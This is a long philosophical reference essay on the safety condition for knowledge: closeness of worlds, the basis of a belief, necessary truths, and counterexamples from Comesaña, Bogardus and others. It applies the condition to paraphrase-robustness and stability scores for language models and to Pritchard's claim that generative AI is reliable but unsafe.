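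A possible world's overall resemblance to ours is a poor guide to how close it is. Bogardus takes an example from Lewis about the final days of Richard Nixon's presidency. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world in which the wire failed and no war followed would look more like ours, but that isn't what would have happened. Bogardus therefore starts from ordinary judgements about what would have happened and uses them to work out which worlds are close.

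Others doubt that these judgements are enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgements hold the past fixed, whereas safety must allow for different pasts, as in the case of the shoes. *Two Notions Of Safety* (Dutant, 2010) develops a puzzle from John Hawthorne that suggests safety needs two notions of closeness, only one of which concerns what could actually have happened in the specific circumstances.

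### How much error is too much?

Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world. Pritchard's 2005 wording allows a few, and in his later work he specifies which close worlds they may be in. The belief must be true in all the very close worlds in which the person forms it in the same way, and in most of the other close ones. A belief that is false in one fairly close world, but in none of the closest, therefore meets Pritchard's condition but not Sosa's or Williamson's.

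Pritchard's reason is that luck comes in degrees. If a sniper's bullet misses one person by a metre and another by a centimetre, both are lucky, but the second is luckier because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. On this view, an error that nearly happened rules out knowledge, but one that would have required slightly more to change may not. Both versions require more than a high probability of being right, as Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, and Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, stress.

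### What counts as the same basis?

A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well and believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well, and she would have believed them. If he could easily have been ill, her belief could easily have been false, but only because she would have based it on what the family told her instead of on seeing him. Nozick used this case to revise his test, and similar examples led Sosa to hold the basis of the belief fixed. The revised condition requires only that she could not easily have been wrong on the basis she actually used.

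Whether a belief meets the safety condition depends on how finely one describes its basis. Someone looking at a pencil on a desk a metre away knows that it is a pencil. As they walk backwards, the pencil becomes a blur and their judgements become guesses. If the basis is "looking", the errors they could easily make from far away count against the belief they form close up, so the condition implies that they don't know it is a pencil even from a metre away. If the basis is "looking from a metre away in good light", those errors are irrelevant.

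Describing the basis of a belief too narrowly makes the safety condition empty. If the basis in Russell's example is "reading a clock that shows the correct time", it never yields a false belief, so the stopped clock would give knowledge. Philosophers call choosing the right level of detail the generality problem, and Williamson acknowledges that safety faces it.

Williamson distinguishes bases very finely, including by facts that the believer can't detect. If one man reliably wears his wedding ring and another does not, inferring from their rings that they are married involves two different bases, even if the rings look identical. Nozick, by contrast, held that people must be able to tell their methods apart. Pritchard rejects that requirement because people are sometimes wrong about how they formed a belief, and what matters is the method they used, not the one they think they used.

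### Other beliefs on the same basis

In another well-known case, someone drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. If they believe "there is a barn in that field", the belief is unsafe, because they could easily have looked at a field with a fake. If they instead believe "that is a barn", where "that" refers to the building they are looking at, the proposition they believe could not easily have been false, because that building is a barn in every close world. If they had looked at a fake, they would have formed a different belief, about a different building.

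Williamson and Pritchard also count false beliefs in other propositions, which avoids the odd result that the change of phrasing turns ignorance into knowledge. For example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads "Oranges are fruits" and the second reads "America is a province of Australia." "Oranges are fruits" could not easily have been false, but Pat could easily have drawn the other card first and believed a falsehood on the same basis.

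In one formulation, Williamson extends the condition to similar propositions and similar bases. If someone knows p on a certain basis, then in any close case where they believe a similar proposition on a similar basis, that proposition must be true. This is the most demanding version, and it requires a measure of similarity for propositions and bases as well as for worlds.

### Necessary truths

A mathematical theorem is a necessary truth, which means it is true in every possible world, so nobody could believe it falsely. If safety only requires that a person couldn't easily have believed the same proposition falsely, then every belief in a theorem is safe, however the person arrived at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't tell which of two equations is right, 42 × 17 = 714 or 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and tosses a coin to decide which to believe. The person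 ends up believing the first, which is true. That belief could not have been false, but it clearly isn't knowledge.

The usual remedy is to ask whether the same method could easily have led to a different, false belief. The coin could easily have picked the second equation, so the method is unsafe. Sosa's 1999 condition applies only to the proposition the person actually believes, so it cannot yield this result.

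A method can also be faulty without any element of chance. Suppose a child thinks that multiplying two numbers means adding them. The child would answer 4 to 2 × 2 every time, however the question was worded. The mistake appears only with a different question, such as 2 × 3, where the child answers 5. The child's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 therefore counts as unsafe only if the safety condition considers errors on neighbouring questions as well as different answers to the same question.

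Whether these beliefs count as safe again depends on how we describe their basis. If the child's basis is "doing arithmetic", then a mathematician who sometimes slips in long division might not know that 2 × 2 = 4 either. If it is "adding the two numbers", the child's belief is unsafe but the mathematician's is unaffected.

The table shows how much depends on whether other propositions count.

| Belief | Basis | Could this belief easily have been false? | Could the basis easily have produced some false belief? |
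|---|---|---|---|
| It is noon | Reading a working clock | No | No |
| It is noon | Reading a stopped clock | Yes | Yes |
| There is a barn in that field | Looking, among many fakes | Yes | Yes |
| That is a barn | Looking, among many fakes | No | Yes |
| 42 × 17 = 714 | Tossing a coin | No | Yes |
| 2 × 2 = 4 | Adding the two numbers | No | Yes |

### Can someone know without being safe?

Several philosophers have argued that safety is not necessary for knowledge. In Comesaña's 2005 case, Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and direct guests down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy at once, and Andy will move the party to Adam's house, down the right road. One guest, unaware of this plan, seriously considers coming disguised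 as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. When the guest asks Judy the way, she says that the party is down the left road.

Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is. Yet the guest could very easily have worn the disguise, and would then have heard the same words from Judy and formed the same belief, which would have been false. If Comesaña is right, the guest's belief is knowledge even though it isn't safe.

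Bogardus rejects this case, although he agrees with its conclusion. He argues that the guest was in danger of error only before deciding against the disguise. At the crossroads, Judy's directions could no longer easily mislead the guest. Similarly, someone who finds a gas mask just before poison gas fills the room was in danger, but is safe once the mask is on.

McBride, in *Safety*, defends the condition with a similar reply. The guest's decision ensures that there is no disguise in any close world, so the belief is safe. McBride then changes the story so that the guest decides by tossing a coin. The belief is now unsafe, because the coin could easily have landed the other way, but it is also less natural to say that the guest knows. If the guest does not know, knowledge is lost along with safety, as the condition predicts. Comesaña disagrees about the coin-toss version, so the defence rests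 partly on a disputed intuition.

The two replies also seem to conflict. By Bogardus's reasoning, the danger is over once the coin has landed, just as it is once the guest has decided. The stopped clock counts as a case of luck only if we assume the person could easily have looked slightly earlier, even though they looked at exactly the right moment. A defender therefore has to explain why the time of the glance can vary while the guest's decision stays fixed.

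Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh gave another counterexample in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge* (2004). Someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery and who would have put a tasteless toxin in the glass if they had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure but could easily have been wrong. Williamson has a reply, because he distinguishes bases for belief finely enough to count drinking pure water and drinking secretly doctored water as different bases. Neta and Rohrbaugh argue that the safety requirement is ambiguous. On one reading it is obviously true but useless for Williamson's argument about the limits of self-knowledge, and on the other it is false.

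### A danger that has not passed

Bogardus designed his own counterexample so that the danger is still present when the person forms the belief. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. Unknown to her, someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby. When it decays, the clock will freeze at 8:22. It could decay at any moment but, against the odds, it hasn't yet. Smith, who nearly always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25, walks in at 8:22, looks at the clock and correctly believes that it is 8:22.

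Bogardus argues that Smith knows the time because she has read an excellent clock that is working perfectly. But the clock could easily have frozen before she arrived. If she had then come in at 8:21 or 8:24, she would have read "8:22" and been wrong.

Some defenders reply that Smith's belief is safe but not safely safe, because the clock was a safe guide but could easily have been an unsafe one. Similarly, someone who crosses a bridge while Godzilla rampages nearby might say that they crossed safely, against the odds. Bogardus answers that the bridge may be sturdy but is not safe, and that a person can gain knowledge by an unsafe method, just as they can reach their destination by an unsafe bridge. A defender could instead deny that Smith knows, but would then have to explain why a threat that never materialised prevents her from knowing.

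Sosa eventually gave up the requirement himself. In his counterexample, a joker shows someone a red surface in white light, but could just as easily have shown them a white surface in red light. Sosa thinks it plausible that the person still knows the surface is red. His later theory holds that a belief is knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. Safety still has a role, because a competence must not easily produce false beliefs in normal conditions. But as Comesaña reads Sosa, it may be impossible to say which conditions are normal without already relying on the idea of knowledge.

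Williamson accepts a similar circularity. He holds that judging whether a case of error is similar enough to matter can depend on judging whether the person knows. Bogardus points out that this protects the condition from counterexamples, because anyone who grants that Smith knows will also conclude that her possible errors are not similar enough to count. But it also means that one can't use the condition as an independent test of whether someone knows, and Williamson warns that anyone who tried would very likely get the wrong answer.

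### Why safety is not enough

A belief can also be safe without being knowledge. If safety depends only on whether a belief in the same proposition could easily have been false, lucky beliefs in theorems are safe, because theorems cannot be false. McBride mentions a non-mathematical case, in which someone believes that the earth revolves around the sun solely because their religion worships the sun. The earth's orbit could not easily have been different, and a devout person could not easily have believed otherwise. Yet this person doesn't seem to know that the earth revolves around the sun.

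In another case, Jones is about to strike a match and believes that it will light, because dry matches of that brand always have. It does light, but because of a rare burst of radiation rather than friction. In every close world it lights in the ordinary way, so his belief is true in all of them, but he still seems to be right by luck. Someone following Williamson could reply that only worlds with the same burst are close. But the match lights in those worlds too, so the belief is still safe, and they have to accept that Jones knew.

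## What would make a stability score a test of safety?

A stability score and the safety condition both concern what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. A robustness test creates some of those cases by asking a model the same question in other forms. Treating the result as a test of safety requires assuming that each part of the test corresponds to a part of the condition.

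| In the test | In the safety condition | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | A belief | The model gives the answer because it takes it to be true |
| The process that turns a question into an answer | The basis of the belief | The same process handles every variant |
| A variant | A close case | The question could easily have come in that form |
| A wrong answer | A false belief | A reply marked wrong commits the model to something false |

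*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that names Berlin when it completes one sentence about the capital of Germany and Hamburg when it completes another. If all four assumptions hold, the model's belief about Berlin is true but unsafe, because the same process leads it to a false belief in a close case.

### Does an answer express a belief?

Pritchard denies that generative AI believes anything. He thinks it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, so it is more like a thermometer than a liar, who has beliefs to misreport. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that language models do have beliefs, because they seem to know a lot about the world and knowing something requires believing it. That argument can't support a test of knowledge, because it assumes that models know things.

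People can also give correct answers that they don't believe. Pritchard borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it, without believing any of it. She would answer every rewording of an exam question correctly, so she would get full marks on a robustness test.

Among people, a sincere statement normally expresses a belief, which is why it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models recognise the absurdity. They largely did, and their acceptance of such sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But the models' reasoning mostly applied a remembered rule about the paradox,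 and their judgements of other speakers did not match what they would say themselves. The models have evidently learned that assertion expresses belief, but this does not show that their own answers express beliefs.

Fierro and colleagues propose a practical definition of belief, under which a model believes a statement if it assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives. By this definition, many benchmark answers are not beliefs, because greedy decoding outputs the most probable answer even if its probability is 30% and its nearest rival's is 28%. Multiple choice makes the problem worse if the model cannot decline to answer, since its pick, right or wrong, may be a guess. Answers are therefore better evidence of belief on free-form questions that allow "I don't know".

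Another approach is to measure the stability of a model's internal beliefs. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes to classify a model's internal state for each statement as "true", "false" or "neither", and treated "true" as belief. They then paired each believed statement P with other statements x that the model did not reject, in the form "Given x, P", and calculated the share of pairs in which the model still believed P. A model may give "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability as "Paris is in France", but if it also does not reject "Oslo is in Sweden", its belief about Oslo is less stable. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did.

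This measure reflects belief more closely than a written reply does, but it is further from a test of safety. It scores how well a belief fits with the model's other beliefs, regardless of whether the belief is true, so a false belief that fits well can have a perfect score.

Even if models have no beliefs, a stability score can bear on the beliefs of their users. Pritchard applies safety to a person who believes something only because the model said it. The basis of the belief is asking the model and accepting its reply, and the close cases are the other ways that person could easily have typed the question. This version needs no theory of machine belief, but it does not cover what the model knows. The question variants used for the score also have to resemble what users actually write.

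### Does a new wording trigger a new basis?

Only errors made on the same basis as the original belief count against its safety, so a defender of the model can answer any failure by claiming that it arose on a different basis. Faghih and colleagues suggest that two equivalent questions may activate different retrieval paths, even if the model has stored the relevant information. If the correct answer came from one path and the error from another, the defender can say that the two paths are different bases.

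The reply has some support in philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson distinguishes bases for belief so finely that seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf count as different bases. A difference in retrieval path seems at least as large as that.

However, the defender can describe the basis only so narrowly. With greedy decoding, a model nearly always gives the same reply to identical text. If every wording had its own basis, a correct answer to a question about an unchanging fact could almost never have a false counterpart on the same basis. Every such answer would be safe, even a lucky guess, and the safety condition would rule out nothing. Describing the basis too narrowly caused the same problem with the stopped clock.

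Williamson's own condition is another reason to reject the reply, because it also counts errors on similar bases. The two paths that a model takes for two phrasings of one question seem similar enough to count. But the condition includes no measure of similarity, so someone defending the reply could dispute this too.

Researchers can describe the basis before they see any results, without mentioning correctness. For example, the basis could be "this model, at these settings and without a search tool, answering a plainly worded question in English". Under that description, replacing a word with a synonym leaves the basis unchanged, but switching on a search tool or translating the question changes it. Evidence about the model's internal workings could justify a finer description, for instance if it showed that one wording led the model to calculate a sum and another led it to recall the answer.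 A change to a wrong answer is not enough to show that the basis changed, because if it were, no failure could ever count against safety.

The objection is weaker when the belief is the user's, because someone who accepts a chatbot's reply relies on the chatbot as a whole, whichever path produced the reply.

### What rewording leaves unchanged

Suppose ten people look at Russell's stopped clock at exactly noon, each from a different angle. All ten correctly conclude that it is noon, so the clock has a strict accuracy of 100%. Its fault appears only if someone looks at another time. Rewording a question is like changing the viewing angle, because the correct answer stays the same.

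A language model can pass a rewording test in the same way. Suppose it learned in training who holds a certain office, and that person has just won re-election by a handful of votes. The model gives the correct name in every wording, but it would have given the same name if the incumbent had lost. Because the incumbent could easily have lost, the belief is unsafe, and no paraphrase will reveal this. The gap between stability and safety is harmless for the capital of France, because the capital could not easily have been another city.

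The source of a fact can also be fragile. If only one web page records the year a small club began, its author could easily have mistyped it, and the model would then have learned the wrong year.

| Question | What could easily have been different | What a test should vary besides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| What do four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each cost? | The model's working | The numbers |
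| What is the capital of France? | The model's recall | Little or nothing |
| When did the club begin, if only one page gives the year? | The model's recall and the year on the page | The training text |
| Who holds the office that a few votes decided? | The model's recall and the election result | The result, as the model's source reports it |

The last two tests are hard to run. If a model reads its answer from a document supplied with the question, a researcher can edit the document and check whether the answer changes with it. If the model learned the fact in training, the researcher would have to retrain it on altered text.

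A rewording test keeps the fact fixed. "Berlin" is the correct answer to every variant of the question about Germany, so the model can go wrong only by giving a different answer. Sosa's 1999 condition considers only the proposition that someone actually believes, and that proposition is true in every variant, so no result of a rewording test could violate the condition. The test bears on safety only under broader versions of the condition, which also count false beliefs in other propositions.

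*Beware of Safety* distinguishes between a belief being safely true and a believer being safe from error, and argues that only the believer's safety matters to us. A stability score measures something like a believer's safety from error.

A stability score comes closest to testing safety in mathematics. The price of the fruit could not have been anything but $22, so a test that keeps the facts fixed misses no cases in which the correct answer would be different. If a model answers $22 to one wording and another sum to the next, it has reached a different, false belief by the same method. The version of safety designed for necessary truths rules this out.

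Even here, rewording covers only part of the condition. A model that has memorised "22" for the fruit problem may pass in every wording, like the child who adds instead of multiplying. If apples cost $4 instead of $3, the total becomes $26, and an answer of $22 shows that the model has memorised the original answer. Faghih and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic*, a benchmark built on this idea, in which small symbolic changes or irrelevant clauses caused large differences in performance.

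There is no agreed rule for how far such changes should go. If a model fails when apples cost $3,847.19, it is unclear whether this counts against its answer about apples at $3. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao examines the rules philosophers have proposed for deciding which other propositions matter. Zhao argues that none of them gives the right verdict on either of two test cases, one of a luckily true belief and one of knowledge.

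### Why "I don't know" is not an error

A belief is unsafe only if the person would believe something false in a close case. As the example of the approaching car showed, forming no belief in a close case does not make a belief unsafe. Under strict accuracy, however, an item fails if the model declines to answer even one variant.

The difference can be large, as GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA in Faghih and colleagues' test show.

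| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Original wording | Average over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| Incorrect | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| Not attempted | 55.8% | 63.6% |

When the questions were reworded, GPT-4o refused to answer more often and gave fewer false answers. Of the questions it attempted, it answered 45% correctly in the original wording and 48% in the paraphrases. Yet its strict accuracy was only 7.6%, so by that measure it lost about six in ten of its correct answers. Some of those losses were false answers and others were only refusals, but the published figures do not separate the two.

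Other measures have the same problem. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) showed models 100 fictional or invented statements, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, and then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. If a model had previously accepted the true statement and now chose "neither", they counted the belief as lost, just as if it had chosen "false". The probe-based measure described earlier keeps "neither" as a separate state, but doubt still lowers the score because a belief survives only if the probability of "true" stays high enough.

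*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly criticizes ordinary accuracy for giving the same score to a model that invents an answer and one that declines to answer. In medicine, admitting a lack of reliable information about a drug interaction is much safer than inventing a dose.

A measure closer to safety, which could be called no-false-answer accuracy, would count the items that a model answers correctly in original form and never answers falsely on a variant. The measure and the example below were invented for this reference, not taken from any published test. Models D and E are each asked ten questions in the original wording (O) and three rewordings (A, B and C). A dash means that the model declined to answer.

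| Question | Model D: O A B C | Model E: O A B C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (each) | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ – ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ ✓ – – | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ |
| 6 | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| 7 to 10 (each) | – – – – | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| Headline accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean accuracy over variants | 50% | 50% |
| Strict accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| No-false-answer accuracy | 50% | 30% |

Only the last of the four metrics can distinguish the models, because E gives false answers to some rewordings of questions 4 and 5, while D declines to answer the same rewordings.

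If the perturbation set includes the original question, no-false-answer accuracy lies between strict and headline accuracy. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, that means between about 7.6% and 19.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini the range is 8.4% to 15.7%, and the true figure is probably near the low end, because the model declined to answer only about 5% of the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues could calculate the exact figure for both models from their existing labels.

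A model that answers only the original wording and declines every variant has a no-false-answer accuracy equal to its headline accuracy, even though its answers have not been tested on any variant. Researchers should therefore also report how many variants the model attempted on the items that pass. For D, this is 12 of the 15 rewordings of questions 1 to 5.

*Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) lists adherence, a condition from Nozick, alongside sensitivity and safety. Adherence requires that a person would still believe the truth if circumstances were slightly different. A model that gives the correct date under one wording and declines to answer under another may satisfy safety but fail adherence. Strict accuracy rightly penalises such a model for failing adherence, but it also penalises failures of safety, so a low score alone doesn't show which condition the model fails.

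### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

One false answer on a valid and close variant counts against safety. Under versions of the safety condition that allow no error in any close case, such an answer is enough to show that the original belief was unsafe, provided that it expresses a belief held on the same basis as the original.

A model that answers Berlin to one wording of a question and Hamburg to another may have no belief about the capital of Germany, rather than an unsafe one. Fierro and colleagues' account leaves room for this interpretation. None of their five definitions of knowledge for language models includes safety, and they connect consistency across paraphrases with a demanding notion of belief, on which a model's beliefs must not contradict one another. If knowledge requires safe belief, the model lacks knowledge on either interpretation.

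Errors due to chance also count, because safety does not depend on why an error could easily have happened. If a chatbot samples its replies at random and often answers the same prompt falsely, its correct answers to that prompt are unsafe even if no rewording affects them. Testing a commercial system with greedy decoding can therefore make it look safer than it is for its users.

A failure on a variant far from the original question shows much less. Few people would ask for the thickness of four books by describing an artist's studio, or begin a conversation with the list of 100 invented statements. A paraphrase that another model found through a long search for errors may be one that no user would write. Such failures reveal a weakness, but someone who asked the question normally may not have been close to getting a wrong answer.

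A clean pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it shows only that the test found no error in the variants it included. Eight passes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Testing more variants of the same kind would lower that limit, but it would not help if the answer is stable for a reason unrelated to whether it is true.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models chose the same wrong answer across most paraphrases of 60% to 75% of its questions about cause and effect, depending on the model. The paper suggests that these questions are ambiguous. Whatever the reason, something other than correctness kept the models' answers stable. The same influence could also stabilize an answer that happens to be right, and that answer would pass a stability test.

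Memorisation can have this effect. It isn't always a fault, since most people know the capital of France from memory, but it is a problem when a model has memorised the answer to a benchmark question without understanding the subject. Rewording also corrects some wrong answers, but memorisation could still explain the answers that stay correct across all rewordings, which are the ones strict accuracy rewards.

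A shortcut can also work in every variant. If the correct option is always the longest, a model that picks the longest option will answer correctly however the question is worded or the options are ordered. Asking the model to explain its answer may expose the shortcut. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes models that take the correct action but explain it wrongly, and treats their success as luck of the kind Gettier described. But a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a better test is to change the question to make the shortcut give the wrong answer.

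## Can a measured frequency show that an error could not easily happen?

According to Pritchard, a source of information can be right 99% of the time and still easily be wrong. He uses "reliable" to mean that the right outcome is highly probable, and "safe" to mean that it could not easily have failed to occur. He argues that generative AI, which includes language models, is reliable but unsafe, so nobody gains knowledge merely by trusting it. If reliability and safety are different properties, even a very low flip rate might not show that an answer is safe, because a flip rate is only a frequency.

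### Reliable but unsafe

The argument runs as follows:

1. Trusting something involves relying on it for some outcome, such as a parachute opening or a source telling the truth.
2. Relying on it is appropriate only if that outcome is safe.
3. Generative AI could easily give false information, although it usually gives true information.
4. So it is not appropriate to rely on it. And since knowledge also requires safety, trusting it is not a route to knowledge.

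To support the second step, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails every time because of a design flaw. He thinks it is reliable but nobody should trust it. The example doesn't separate reliability from safety very well, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse the jump, however well made the parachute is. He also says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute for safety, not because the main one is unreliable. But if each fails independently 1% of the time, the reserve cuts the chance of a fatal failure to 1 in 10,000, so probability explains the practice equally well.

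For the third step, he points to hallucinations, in which a chatbot presents invented facts or sources as real. He also mentions systems that describe one image correctly but fail on another that looks the same to humans. Chatbots usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user objects, which he takes as a sign that they were neither confused nor lying. Borrowing a term from Johan Fredrikzon, he attributes the errors to "epistemic indifference". On this view, a system is usually accurate because it imitates experts, not because it aims at the truth.

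Pritchard gives no error rates or flip rates. His evidence shows that false outputs occur, but not how close any particular correct answer came to being false. An invented reference in a reply about an obscure court case is weak evidence that a model could easily get the capital of France wrong. The image errors are more relevant because a tiny change to the input produces them. But if finding the right pixels to change takes a deliberate search, ordinary photographs may rarely trigger such errors.

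The paper appeared in August 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply so far. Nikolaj Pedersen had defended a similar conclusion that February at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), arguing that many true beliefs people form by relying on AI are unsafe and so are not knowledge. Pedersen also drew on research into imperceptibly altered images.

Neither conclusion rules out learning from AI. Pritchard allows that someone who looks out for hallucinations and checks the output can gain knowledge with its help, because the belief then has independent support. He also leaves open whether future kinds of AI could be safe.

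### The model's knowledge and the user's

Pritchard thinks that generative AI has no beliefs and so knows nothing, and that it is unsafe, so people who rely on it don't gain knowledge either. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because people can learn something from a source that doesn't believe it. They learn the temperature from a thermometer, and Pritchard says that the creationist schoolteacher's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches about evolution.

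The two questions call for different measurements:

| | Does the model know? | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| System to test | The model in one fixed configuration | The product as people use it, with its normal sampling and search settings |
| Variants | Small changes to the question | Wordings that users would actually type |
| Most relevant result | Whether the item counts towards no-false-answer accuracy | The share of replies to that question that are false |
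| Other errors that may count | False answers to closely related questions | False replies to anything the user would believe on the same basis |

The last row can matter a lot to users. GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, so someone who believed everything it said about obscure facts would often be wrong, even if one particular answer never changed.

At the same conference, John Greco described several ways to understand how people gain knowledge from generative AI, including treating the AI as an external instrument or as an artificial agent. He suggested that different ones may suit different technologies. Ted Mark proposed treating a language model as a reporter of what some authority would say. On his account, the user's belief is justified only if the model reliably reports the content of the authority's statement and the user has good reason to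 think so. A measured frequency could directly support the claim that the model is reliable, but Mark's conditions are for justified belief, which may fall short of knowledge.

In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a puzzle that makes it harder to say who knows. Suzy carries out a million deductions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong without her noticing. The chance of at least one mistake is about 63%, but she happens to make none. If correct deduction from something known always gives knowledge, Suzy knows her conclusion. John can't follow the deductions and simply believes whatever she concludes. He doesn't seem to know it, just as he couldn't learn the weather from a very unreliable barometer that happened to be right. Yet his belief is true in the same close worlds as hers, so safety cannot explain the difference.

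A user who reads only the last line of a model's long chain of reasoning is in a similar position to John. A stability score for the final answer would be the same for the model and the user, so it could not show that one of them knows the answer and the other does not.

### Lotteries and falling marbles

Pritchard's lottery example separates safety from probability better than the parachute does. Someone correctly believes that their national lottery ticket has lost, based only on the enormous odds against winning. Pritchard says they do not know this, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. They would know it if they had read the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers take care to print the right numbers. This fits the intuition that it seems wrong to tear up a ticket because of the odds alone.

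Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, and a newspaper misprints one football score in 100,000. Someone who believes their ticket has lost, only because of the odds, is then a hundred times less likely to be wrong than someone who believes a score they read in the paper. Yet most people would say that the reader knows the score and the ticket holder doesn't know the ticket has lost.

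Each ticket in a lottery of *n* tickets has a 1/*n* chance of winning. *Three conceptions of risk* explains that this chance shrinks as *n* grows, but each possible win stays just as close to the actual world. A language model that samples its replies at random is like a lottery at every token. Suppose better training cuts the chance of a false answer to some question from 1% to 0.01%. If the lottery is the right comparison, the false answer is now less likely but just as close, so the true answer is still unsafe.

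Williamson draws the same distinction when he describes safety as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". Safety depends on whether an error occurs in a close world, not on how probable the error is. He accepts that a conclusion can also be safe but objectively improbable. Someone who knows each of a great many statements and correctly deduces that all of them are true can know this conclusion too, even though the many small risks add up to make it improbable.

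However, if every error with any chance of happening were close, people would know very little. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio give the example of a dropped marble. Under quantum mechanics, it has a minute chance of passing through the floor, yet people surely know that it will land on the floor.

Tying the closeness of a possibility to its chance in this way would also give absurd results for language models. Sampling from the full range of tokens gives every token some chance, so no sampled answer could be safe. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, a different answer would have no chance, so even a lucky guess about an unchanging fact would be safe. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology* describes a similar problem for people, where knowledge of the past becomes too easy and knowledge of the future too hard.

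A more modest principle is that an outcome with a high chance is close. This is hard to deny, since a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. But Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that even this principle causes trouble:

1. A huge number of people each drop a marble, and each seems to know that their own marble will land on the floor.
2. If there are enough marbles, the chance that at least one passes through the floor is high.
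3. By the principle, there is a close world in which at least one does.
4. The owner of that marble has a false belief in that world, so the owner doesn't know where the marble will land after all.
5. Everyone has the same evidence, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know. But if none of them do, whether one person knows depends on how many strangers are dropping marbles.

The same thing happens with a benchmark. If each of 1,000 correct answers has an independent 0.5% chance of failing when the question is asked again, the chance that at least one fails is 99.3%. But the number of other questions in the benchmark should not affect whether the answer about the capital of France is safe.

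Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe three ways to avoid this conclusion without denying that people know about the future. The table's last column applies each to language models.

| Way out | Main cost | What a low failure rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Allow false beliefs in a small share of close worlds | People could know that a lottery ticket will lose, and might know two facts without being able to know both together | That the answer is probably safe, if the tested variants fairly represent the close cases |
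| Judge closeness separately for each belief | People might again know two facts without being able to know both together | Nothing about this answer unless the rate comes from variants of the same question |
| Deny that a high chance makes an outcome close | This cuts the link between knowledge and danger that made safety attractive | Nothing directly, and a high failure rate would not directly show that an answer is unsafe |

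Suppose knowledge requires truth in at least 90% of close worlds. Two facts that are each true in 94% of them might both be true in only 88%, so someone could know each fact without knowing that both are true.

In *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson points out that some of the central issues arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge, so the marbles are not a reason to prefer a rival theory to safety. But anyone who uses the lottery to dismiss low failure rates has to explain why a winning ticket is a close possibility and a tunnelling marble is not. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio find it desperately difficult to explain why people can't know that a ticket will lose when so much of what they seem to know carries similar risks.

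Pritchard's version of safety partly adopts the first solution, because it forbids errors in the closest worlds but allows a few in those slightly further away. A test of that version would need two standards. A model would have to answer correctly after every trivial change, such as an extra space, but could fail on a small share of the larger rewordings. The failure rate would matter for the second standard but could not replace the first.

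### What one flip can show

A failure rate can be evidence about safety even if safety is not a probability. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, how easily something could happen mostly corresponds to how probable it is. For example, an old car that is always on the brink of breaking down is likely to break down and could easily do so. A low failure rate is therefore some reason to think that an answer is safe, but it is a weaker reason if the remaining errors, like lottery wins, are rare but could happen as easily as the correct answers.

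Flips can show how close a correct answer came to being wrong, which an overall accuracy of, say, 90% does not show. Similarly, pulling the cord of Pritchard's parachute in slightly different ways might reveal its flaw, while a count of successful jumps would not. If replacing one word with a common synonym turns a correct answer into a false one, the researcher has found an error and can judge how close it is from the change itself, without needing a frequency. One such error among 300 variants is a failure rate of only 0.3%, but on the strict versions of safety it is enough to make the original answer unsafe, if the earlier assumptions about belief and basis hold.

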